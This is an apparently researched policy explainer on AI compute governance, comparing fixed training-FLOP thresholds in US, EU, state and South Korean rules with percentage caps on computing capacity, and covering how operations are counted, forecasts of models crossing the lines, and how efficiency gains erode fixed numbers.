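# Fixed FLOP thresholds and percentage caps on AI compute: how each works, ages and can be checked

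## What the two kinds of rule measure

A compute threshold is a legal line that identifies powerful AI models by the amount of computation used to train them. Training adjusts a model to fit a large body of data, which takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Models trained with more computation have generally been more capable, and the United States and Europe have based rules on that pattern. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked on returning to office, required companies to report on models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

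Both of these are fixed thresholds, absolute numbers that stay the same until somebody amends them. A different proposal, the share cap, would forbid any one company or country to hold more than a set percentage of the world's AI computing capacity. A fixed threshold on training measures the computation used to train one model, while a share cap measures the computing capacity one owner holds, so the two rules use different units.

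### Operations and operations per second

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic step, such as one multiplication. The amount of computing is measured in FLOP, and its speed in FLOP per second, or FLOP/s. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares the computing that goes into a model to the distance a car has traveled. By the same comparison, a chip's FLOP/s is the car's speed.

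The amount of computation a chip performs is its speed multiplied by the time it runs. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of an Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. The executive order's threshold is about 500,000 times that, which is why developers train big models on many thousands of chips at once.

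The Nvidia H100 is a more recent chip, and analysts often use it as a yardstick for AI hardware in general. It manages about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. (Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so a quoted speed means little without the precision attached.) Suppose a developer has 100,000 of them and gets 40% of their theoretical speed in practice:

- 100,000 chips × 10^15 FLOP/s = 10^20 FLOP/s at full speed
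- 40% of 10^20 = 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s in practice
- 10^26 FLOP ÷ (4 × 10^19 FLOP/s) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The 40% is an assumption, but a figure well below 100% is normal. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites both bottlenecks as reasons why theoretical speed overstates a cluster's actual speed.

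A developer with fewer chips can also reach the same total by training for longer. At the same efficiency, a developer with only 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. A training total alone therefore does not show how large the cluster was.

Writers use "FLOPs" as the plural of FLOP and "FLOPS" for operations per second, and the two get confused. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for instance, describes compute thresholds as often measured in operations per second, but the levels it lists, 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26, are total operations used in training. A rate of 10^26 operations per second would require 100 billion H100s.

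### Training compute and computing capacity

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train one model. Lawyers and engineers can argue about which operations to include, but once training is over, the developer cannot lower the figure by selling chips.

Computing capacity is the number of operations per second that an owner's chips can perform, whether or not they are in use. It changes with every delivery of hardware. Since owners hold a mixture of chips, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two.

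The two quantities differ because training is only one use of a chip. Developers also run experiments and, above all, run finished models for customers, which is called inference. A single answer takes very little computing compared with a training run, but across hundreds of millions of users, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes, total inference compute can exceed a model's training compute by several orders of magnitude.

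A company that owns 300,000 H100s and uses them all to serve a model licensed from someone else has a huge capacity but has trained nothing, so no training threshold applies to it. If another company owns no chips but rents 100,000 from a cloud provider for a month and trains a model past 10^26 FLOP, a training threshold would cover that model. A rule about chip ownership would miss the second company, although a rule about *control* of chips might not.

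The 2023 executive order used both quantities. Besides the training threshold, it had a reporting requirement for computing clusters, meaning groups of linked chips, with a capacity above 10^20 FLOP/s. As Heim and Koessler point out, that requirement applied to merely possessing the infrastructure, whatever its use. The 100,000 H100s in the calculation above have a combined capacity of exactly 10^20 FLOP/s, so a cluster at the order's capacity threshold could have crossed its training threshold in about a month. The slower developer with 10,000 chips would eventually have crossed the training threshold too, with a cluster at a tenth of the capacity threshold.

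The order's threshold applied to each cluster, not to a company's total, so a company with five separate sites of 60,000 H100s each would have had three times the threshold capacity without any one site reaching it. A share cap would have to add the sites together.

### Three choices in every compute rule

Anyone writing a compute threshold or cap has to decide what to measure, how to express the number, and what happens to those who exceed it. People often conflate these decisions, but a legislator could make each one separately.

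Whether a rule measures one model's training or one actor's capacity, its limit can be absolute or relative. An absolute limit, such as 10^26 FLOP, stays the same whatever the rest of the industry does. A relative limit changes with what others do. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) study what they call frontier-connected thresholds, which are set relative to the largest training run to date. A threshold at one tenth of that run would rise tenfold if somebody trained a model with ten times as much compute as any before it.

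Putting the two choices together gives four kinds of rule, and each has a real or proposed example.

| | Absolute number | Relative number |
|---|---|---|
| **One model's training** | The 2023 executive order's reporting line at 10^26 operations | A frontier-connected threshold, for example one tenth of the largest training run to date |
| **Computing capacity** | The same order's reporting line for clusters at 10^20 FLOP/s | A share cap: no actor may hold more than a set percentage of world capacity |

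An absolute capacity rule can count chips instead of FLOP/s. Capital Brief, citing a Bloomberg story from March 2026, described a draft US export rule with tiers based on the number of chips. Shipments of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors would get a fairly simple review, and the host government would have to get involved once one company had more than 200,000 of them in a single country. The draft was not final and could have been changed or dropped. Such a rule is easy to administer because officials can count chips, but when a faster chip comes out, the threshold loses its meaning unless officials count each new chip as an equivalent number of old ones.

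The effect of a percentage cap depends on what the percentage is taken of. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move computing away from research that makes models more capable, and they estimate the effect of capping that research at 15% of a company's own computing. A company that doubled its stock of chips could therefore double its capabilities research and stay within the cap. A share cap instead limits a company to a percentage of the whole world's computing capacity. The company could do whatever research it liked, but could not buy more chips once it reached the limit.

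That leaves the consequence. A trigger is a line whose crossing brings duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. A ceiling is a line that nobody may cross. The 10^26 and 10^25 lines are triggers: it was legal to train a model above either of them. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers an actual ceiling, a regime in which governments prohibit training runs above a specified amount of compute while people go on using existing models. The essay Keep the Future Human illustrates its own proposal with two ceilings, 10^27 FLOP for training a model and 10^20 FLOP/s for running one. (The second is in the units of capacity, but it limits how fast an AI may run, not how many chips an owner may have.)

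The vocabulary is inconsistent here too. Al Ramiah and colleagues call 10^25 FLOP an "initial ceiling", but crossing it would bring closer scrutiny, which makes it a trigger. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) criticizes policies that rely on "FLOP ceilings", but the American and European thresholds it discusses don't forbid anything.

A trigger can tolerate much more error than a ceiling. If a trigger catches a harmless model, the developer has to fill in forms and run tests it did not need to run, whereas a ceiling would stop anyone from building the model. Even triggers draw objections. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, warned on November 30 that a proposed federal cutoff at 10^25 could burden smaller developers and favor richer ones. The size of that burden depends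 mostly on what developers would have to do after crossing the cutoff. Heim and Koessler defend training compute as an "initial filter" and argue that it should generally not decide by itself which safety measures a developer must take. Their argument therefore supports triggers, and someone who wants a ceiling will need further arguments.

Ceilings also require more enforcement than triggers. To enforce its prohibition, the regime in *The Closing Window* would move clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centers, track chip production, and restrict some kinds of research. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and Belfield (2024) describe three uses of compute policy as giving governments visibility into AI development, allocating computing resources, and enforcing restrictions. A trigger mainly provides visibility, while a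 ceiling on training is a form of enforcement. A ceiling on shares would also involve some allocation, since the chips that one company may not hold will go to someone else or never be made.

A percentage of world capacity can serve as a trigger for regulation or as a ceiling on holdings, and Greg Jensen, managing chief investment officer of the hedge fund Bridgewater, has suggested both. *算力已成不可或缺的基础资源，桥水：应对AI算力巨头进行监管*, an article by 杨 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, reports his comments from an interview that Bridgewater's *Greg Jensen* page dates to September 17, 2026. As a trigger, Jensen proposed extra regulation for any company with more than a certain share of American or global computing, say 5%, on the model of the added supervision that large banks receive. He also said that a ceiling on how much computing one company may hold would be acceptable, and compared it to the position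 limits in some financial markets. The article gives no percentage for this ceiling, so the 5% should not be read as a proposed cap. *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026) lists the 5% oversight line among the firm's policy proposals and does not mention the limit on holdings.

### Two aims

The first aim of compute rules is to find models that may be dangerous. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute suits this purpose because it correlates imperfectly with capability and because a developer can estimate it before training starts. A regulator can then examine a few models closely and leave the rest alone.

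The other aim is to keep any one actor from holding too much power, which is a concern even if no particular model is dangerous. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) argues that control over computing, data, models and distribution lets a few companies shape the conditions under which everyone else uses AI. The same worry applies to states. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses "balance of power guarantees" that would stop one country from getting too far ahead of the others.

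Training compute is a rough measure of how dangerous a model might be, and computing capacity is a rough measure of how much power a company holds. A company with a third of the world's chips could train only small, harmless models and still concern someone worried about power. A modest laboratory could train one very dangerous model with a negligible share of world capacity.

### What the usual comparison mixes up

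The usual comparison is between a fixed training threshold and a share cap, which sit at opposite corners of the table above. Some of the differences between them come from measuring capacity instead of training, and others from using a percentage instead of an absolute number. The consequences usually differ too, since the fixed thresholds in the American order and the EU Act trigger obligations, while a share cap sets a maximum. A reader who finds the share cap alarmingly strict may be reacting only to this difference in consequences.

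In an April 2025 forecast, Kumar and Manning compared fixed and relative thresholds using the same measure, training compute. They expected the number of new models above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP to grow faster each year through 2028, whereas a threshold one order of magnitude below the largest training run would catch a median of 14 to 16 models a year throughout. Since the measure was the same, the fixed thresholds catch more and more models because they are absolute numbers. A fixed threshold for capacity, such as the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold for clusters, would likewise catch more and more clusters as chips got faster and data centers got bigger.

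What a rule measures affects which companies it covers, whether its limit is a fixed number or a percentage. A training rule would cover a company that trains on rented chips but not one that uses its own chips only to serve customers, while an ownership rule would do the opposite.

A regulator needs to know the world's total computing capacity, at least approximately, only when a rule both limits capacity and sets the limit as a share of that total. A fixed limit on capacity requires no knowledge of anyone else's chips, and a training threshold tied to the frontier requires only the size of the largest training run.

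## The fixed lines in law and how operations are counted

The number 10^26 began as a stopgap. Executive Order 14110 told the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models and computing clusters companies would have to report, and to update that definition regularly. Until then companies were to go by three interim figures, which appear in the order's text in the Federal Register (2023):

- more than 10^26 operations for training any model
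- more than 10^23 operations for training a model mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster, meaning machines in one data center on a network of over 100 gigabits per second

The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because even a fairly small model of DNA or proteins might help someone design a pathogen.

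A company above either model threshold had to tell the government what it was training or planning to train and who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up). It also had to describe its security and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behavior. Cluster owners had to report where their clusters were and how much computing power each had. President Trump ended these requirements when he revoked the order in January 2025, but three American states and South Korea have since used the 10^26 threshold in their own rules.

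| Rule | Line for one model | Further test | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Over 10^26; over 10^23 for biological-sequence models | None | Report training, security and red-team results | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Over 10^25 | Provider can rebut the presumption | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | In force |
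| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a safety framework and model reports; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Much as California, with 72 hours for incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Same as California | Much as New York, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
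| South Korea's enforcement decree | At least 10^26 | State-of-the-art technology, among other criteria | Manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life | In force since January 22, 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $50 million for any duties as a frontier developer | Much as California, plus outside audits every six months | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Over 10^26 | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending | Safety framework and yearly audit; licensed assessors for the top tier | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

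### Europe's presumption

The European number has a different legal role from the American one. The AI Act's underlying criterion is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", which *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the Act as defining as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. That is a relative standard, and the 10^25 line in Article 51 only creates a presumption that a model meets it.

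The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* explains that a provider can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. A company that used 3 × 10^25 operations to train a mediocre model could therefore, in principle, rebut it. The American state laws allow no such rebuttal and treat any general-purpose model above 10^26 operations as a "frontier model", regardless of its capabilities.

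The European Commission issued guidelines on these rules in July 2025. According to Rijo, they add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, above which a model that generates text, images or video counts as general-purpose. A provider whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission.

### The states and South Korea

California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a model using more than 10^26 operations (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law places heavier duties only on "large" frontier developers, those whose revenue, combined with their affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, comply with it, and regularly send the state a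 summary of any assessment they make of the risks from using their models internally.

A revenue test spares small firms, but a young laboratory can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it has any revenue. Under California's law, such a laboratory would have only the lighter duties.

Amendments in March 2026 gave New York nearly the same definitions. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the amendments removed the additional requirement of a minimum computing cost of $100 million and the coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models that developers train to imitate a bigger one. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

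California had also tried a cost test in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill would have covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. As computing got cheaper, the cost condition would have exempted more models above 10^26 operations.

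Illinois followed in July 2026. The definitions in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* match California's. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the main new requirement is a yearly audit by an independent third party.

South Korea's threshold comes from the decree that implements its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The law firm Cooley (2026) describes the duties for systems at or above 10^26 FLOP as a risk-management plan and user protection throughout the system's life. According to ZwillGen, another law firm, these duties apply to a model only if it also meets other criteria, including that it represent state-of-the-art technology.

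### Drafts in Washington

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026. It keeps the 10^26 line but changes the revenue test. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a company would need more than $50 million in revenue to count as a frontier developer, whereas the states use revenue only to identify large frontier developers. For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating the development of AI models, which would probably suspend much of the three state laws.

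The two sponsors introduced the frontier-safety part of that draft as a separate bill on July 23, according to the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines developers by their spending as well as their sales. A large frontier developer must have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI over the past three years. For a very large one, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Since a company must meet both conditions, a heavily funded laboratory with nothing to sell would still fall outside both definitions.

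Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has circulated its own draft bill. According to Politico's account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The power to block a model would therefore depend on expected harm, regardless of how many operations went into training. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised changes after safety advocates objected that the draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

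### Why 10^26 and 10^25

The Center for Data Innovation sees no strong technical basis for either number. When Biden signed the order in October 2023, no model on the market had passed 10^26 operations. The order's model threshold was aimed at the next generation, and in practice it made developers report their plans. The first model to pass it was Grok 3, from Elon Musk's xAI, in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

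The European threshold was much closer to what developers had already built. Rijo cites a count by the research group Epoch AI, in which the first model at or above 10^25 FLOP was OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023. By June 2025 the count had reached 33 models from 12 developers.

Later lawmakers had a further reason to choose 10^26, which was that other lawmakers had chosen it. South Korea's government cited the American standard when it explained its decree. California's SB 53 directs a state agency to recommend updates to its definitions every year and to align them with any federal definition, so far as that suits the law's purpose. Agreement of this kind is useful to companies, which can do one calculation for several governments, but it adds no evidence that danger begins at 10^26. (Whether a federal line should sit at 10^25 instead is now a matter of open dispute.)

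### Two ways to count

The American definitions don't specify how to count operations, and Heim and Koessler noted in 2024 that no standard method existed. Developers and analysts mostly use two methods.

One starts from the model. A language model reads its training data as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it has a large number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, so another 4. Hence:

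training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The other starts from the hardware, as the earlier calculation with 100,000 H100s did:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilization × time

Utilization, the share of peak speed achieved in practice, was 40% in that calculation. Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, keeping 25,000 H100s busy for 70 days at 40% utilization.

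- From the model: 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP
- From the hardware: 25,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (70 × 86,400 seconds) ≈ 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The model is over the European line and under the American one.

The agreement between the two methods depends on the 40% utilization figure. A developer usually calculates utilization by dividing the count from the model by the theoretical peak, so its two estimates aren't really independent. An outsider who knows only the number of chips and the dates has to guess the utilization. The hardware estimate would be 4.5 × 10^25 at 30% utilization and 7.6 × 10^25 at 50%, which makes no legal difference here. But if training had lasted 140 days, the estimate would be 9 × 10^25 at 30% and 1.2 × 10^26 at 40%, so whether the model appeared to meet California's definition of a frontier model would depend on the guess.

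The count from the model can also be wrong. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. For a model that has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, entering the full trillion would overstate training compute twentyfold.

Heim and Koessler don't think the details of the counting method matter much, because the compute behind the largest training runs has been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, an error of 20% amounts to roughly seven weeks of growth. That seems right for a legislator choosing between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, but the details matter more to a company whose model comes out at 9.5 × 10^25, because a 20% error could determine whether it crosses the 10^26 threshold.

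### What counts as training

What to include in the count is a more serious disagreement than how to do the arithmetic.

**Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.** After the main training run, called pre-training, developers adjust a model with smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning) or by rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). SB 53 counts the operations used for all of this, along with any other "material modifications", and New York and Illinois use the same wording. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, similarly counts every activity meant to improve the model before release.

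Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance concerns pre-training, and that developers fine-tune the same model so often that recounting each time would be impractical. They also argue that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest case they knew of, leaving aside one small robotics model). The 1% figure dates from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, so this last argument has weakened.

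The same paper cites estimates that improvements after pre-training can be worth as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A fixed threshold can miss these gains whether or not fine-tuning is counted. For example, a model pre-trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned with another 1% stays under 10^26 either way, although it may now perform like a model with several times the compute.

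It is also unclear how SB 53 treats a company that fine-tunes another's model. The law counts the original training run in the model's total, which suggests that a small firm adapting another company's 10^26-operation model would have a frontier model. But the law defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power. The small firm has not, so on that reading it is exempt. The vetoed SB 1047 covered this case with a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model.

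**Synthetic data.** Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Recital 111 counts the generation of such data as part of training compute, whereas SB 53 does not mention it. Writing a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, so a 500-billion-parameter model that wrote 50 trillion tokens would use 5 × 10^25 operations, even if the developer kept only the best tenth. Adding this to the model in the worked example would raise its total from 6 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26, and a lawyer could argue either way about whether that model exceeded SB 53's threshold.

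**Discarded runs.** Developers abandon some training runs and carry out many small ones just to choose settings. SB 53 uses the singular phrase "the original training run", which seems to exclude both. Recital 111 is vaguer and might include them, since an experiment that taught the developer how to train a better model was arguably meant to enhance that model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler count only the final large run. Their rule is the easiest to apply, but it ignores the compute used to work out how to train the model.

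**Low-precision arithmetic.** The American texts count "integer or floating-point operations" and set no precision, so an 8-bit multiplication counts as much as a 32-bit one. This causes little trouble for a training total, because the count from the model is the same at any precision. To count from hardware, an analyst has to know which precision the developer used, since an H100 is about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16. The problem affected the executive order's cluster threshold more, because that threshold referred to theoretical maximum capacity. About 50,000 H100s would reach it at 8-bit precision, half as many as at 16-bit.

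The European threshold refers only to floating-point operations. Read literally, it would exclude any training done in integer arithmetic. That matters little today because developers train mostly with floating-point numbers, but this could change, so Heim and Koessler use the broader term "operations".

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute, despite the uncertainty in counting it, works better than any alternative as a first filter, which has to work early and cheaply. Tests of dangerous capabilities track risk better, but they can't be run until the model exists. The number of users is unknown until release. Training compute can be calculated from the developer's own plans, and a cloud provider can check the figure afterwards without learning how the model works. It also rises with the cost of training, so a high threshold exempts small developers.

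The case for compute thresholds rests on a chain of correlations. More compute lowers a model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, in regular patterns called scaling laws. Lower loss usually goes with greater capability, and greater capability can bring greater danger. Each correlation is weaker than the one before. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a cruder guide to risk than to capability, so they would use capability tests to choose safety measures.

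They also argue that compute thresholds are hard to dodge, because a developer who trains with less compute gets a weaker and therefore less worrying model. That holds for a given model design and training method, but not for distillation, which, as the Center for Data Innovation points out, lets a developer pass on much of a large model's ability to a small one at a fraction of the cost. The threshold is still useful in that case, since somebody had to train the large model first and would probably have crossed the threshold in doing so. The regulator would then know that a model with such abilities existed, but not necessarily who had a copy.

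The cost argument also has a weakness. Legislators added revenue tests, which suggests that compute alone is not a good enough guide to which developers are rich.

### Fixed numbers as ceilings

All the laws in the table use their numbers as triggers. A draft international treaty by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would use one as a ceiling. States that joined would prohibit the development, deployment, possession and use of any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold", initially 10^24 operations, for both civilian and military purposes. Between a lower "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 and the moratorium threshold, developers and users would have to show that they were following safety rules. Miotti and Wasil offer the draft as a template, and no government has adopted it.

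These numbers are very low. The ceiling is a tenth of the European trigger and a hundredth of the American one. Because it covers possession and use, it would outlaw GPT-4 and every other model in Epoch's count of 33. At 40% utilization, 1,000 H100s would reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about a month, and a single H100 would reach the Danger Threshold in the same time. The 10^27 ceiling in Keep the Future Human serves much the same purpose but is a thousand times higher.

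Heim and Koessler's argument is little help in choosing between them. They accept precautionary measures based on compute alone, but only if regulators can later lift those that prove unnecessary. The treaty partly allows for this, since a future international agency could remove the ceiling once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level and more advanced AI safely. Showing this would be much harder than showing that one particular model is harmless.

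The draft counts only 32-bit floating-point operations, but developers now do most of their training at 16 bits or fewer. A lawyer who read the definition literally could argue that a huge training run involved hardly any FLOP. This would be easy to fix. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge a harder problem in the text, which is that dangerous systems will take less and less computing to build as methods improve. They would have the member states review the ceiling at least once a year.

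## How a fixed number goes out of date

Miotti and Wasil worry that dangerous systems will take less and less computing to build, and this concern applies to triggers as well as ceilings. A developer with better methods can train a very capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that model would not count as a frontier model under the laws in California, New York and Illinois. As computing gets cheaper and AI budgets grow, more models also exceed the threshold, including some unexceptional ones.

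### More models cross the line

Kumar and Manning made their April 2025 forecast by working down from the world's total AI computing to individual models. They took most of their inputs from 296 models, dating from 2017 to 2023, in Epoch AI's database of notable models. They assumed that:

- the total computing used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year
- developers would spend 40% of it on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and to running finished models
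- the largest training run each year would usually take between 5% and 50% of all training compute
- models within a factor of ten of the largest would together take about 90% of training compute, the next size class down about 9%, and so on

They then drew models at random until they had used up the compute for each size class, and repeated this 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecast for the total number of models above each threshold by the end of the year, with the 90% interval in parentheses.

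| Line | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| 10^27 | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |

The 4.1-fold annual growth rate combines two figures. Training compute in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while another forecast put the growth of all AI computing at 3.4-fold a year. Kumar and Manning gave the lower figure three times the weight, a choice they call subjective.

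The forecast number of new models changed much less from year to year when the threshold was set relative to the largest run. The median forecast was 6 to 8 new models a year within a factor of about three of the largest run, 14 to 16 within a factor of ten, and 20 to 24 within a factor of about thirty.

This flatness follows almost directly from the assumptions. If the largest run always takes a similar share of training compute, and the models near it always take 90%, then doubling the world's training compute makes every model twice as big and leaves the number near the top unchanged. The real counts vary more, with 7 models in the database within a factor of ten of the largest for 2020, then 19, 16 and 11 for the next three years. But they don't rise steadily, which is some evidence that the assumptions are reasonable.

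Kumar and Manning also ran their model for 2020 to 2023, and every actual count fell within its 90% interval. That test is weaker than it sounds because they had set the model's parameters using data from the same years.

Epoch's later counts are a better test, though they cover only a short period. Epoch counted 24 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, about 30 in April 2025 and 33 in June. Another half-year at that pace would have brought the total into the forties, close to the median forecast of 45. Epoch knew of only two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025.

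The forecast could be too low or too high. The database leaves out obscure models, so the true numbers are probably somewhat higher, although few models near the frontier are obscure. But many of Epoch's compute figures are outsiders' estimates, and Anthropic now says outsiders have usually overestimated the compute behind its models. That makes the 10^26 row less reliable than the 10^25 row.

The totals also don't show how many models a regulator would have to supervise. The EU would not regulate a model available only in China, for example, but it might regulate companies that modify someone else's model.

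### What 10^26 operations cost

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours. If renting an H100 cost $2 an hour in October 2023, when Biden signed the executive order, a training run of that size would have cost about $140 million, not counting staff or failed experiments.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. Over the three years and two months to December 2026, that is a factor of 2.3, so the same run would now cost about $60 million. The factor of 2.3 does not depend on the $2 price, which is an assumption; real rental prices move with demand. A developer who also switched from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic could roughly halve the cost again, because the American definitions count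 both kinds of operation equally.

On these figures, a run just above 10^26 operations would have exceeded the $100 million cost threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047 if it had been done in 2023, but not by late 2025.

However, cheaper chips explain only a small part of the growth in model size. Kumar and Manning cite an estimate that frontier training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If falling prices account for a factor of 1.3, the remaining factor of three or more must come mostly from companies spending more. Growth could therefore slow abruptly if investors lost patience, though chips would probably keep getting cheaper.

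### Capable models fall below it

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure its growth by how much less compute a later developer needs to match an earlier result.

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) cites a faster estimate for image recognition, a halving every nine months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a threefold improvement a year for language models.

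A newer estimate is about twice that. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first needed a way to compare models that had taken different tests. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used them to place every model on a single scale of capability, C. They then related capability to training compute, F:

C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is how much capability a model gains from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k by comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with ln(F) reduced by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, which is about one-sixth of the compute (e^1.77 ≈ 5.9).

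The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from only three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The estimated yearly improvement is fourfold for one family, fivefold for another and twentyfold for the third, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. They also left out distilled models, so the estimate excludes gains from distillation.

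Experiments at a much smaller scale suggest slower progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using public datasets and model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025. They found that better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better designs 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or a little under twofold a year.

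But their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, one ten-millionth of the American threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many improvements help big training runs much more than small ones. In one example with invented numbers, a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. Small experiments may therefore understate the progress that matters for a threshold at 10^26.

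To see what these rates would mean for a law, suppose that a legislature in October 2023 wanted to cover every model at least as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations using that year's methods. To go on covering the same capability, it would have had to lower the line every year:

| | Twofold a year | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
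| October 2024 | 5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| October 2025 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| October 2026 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

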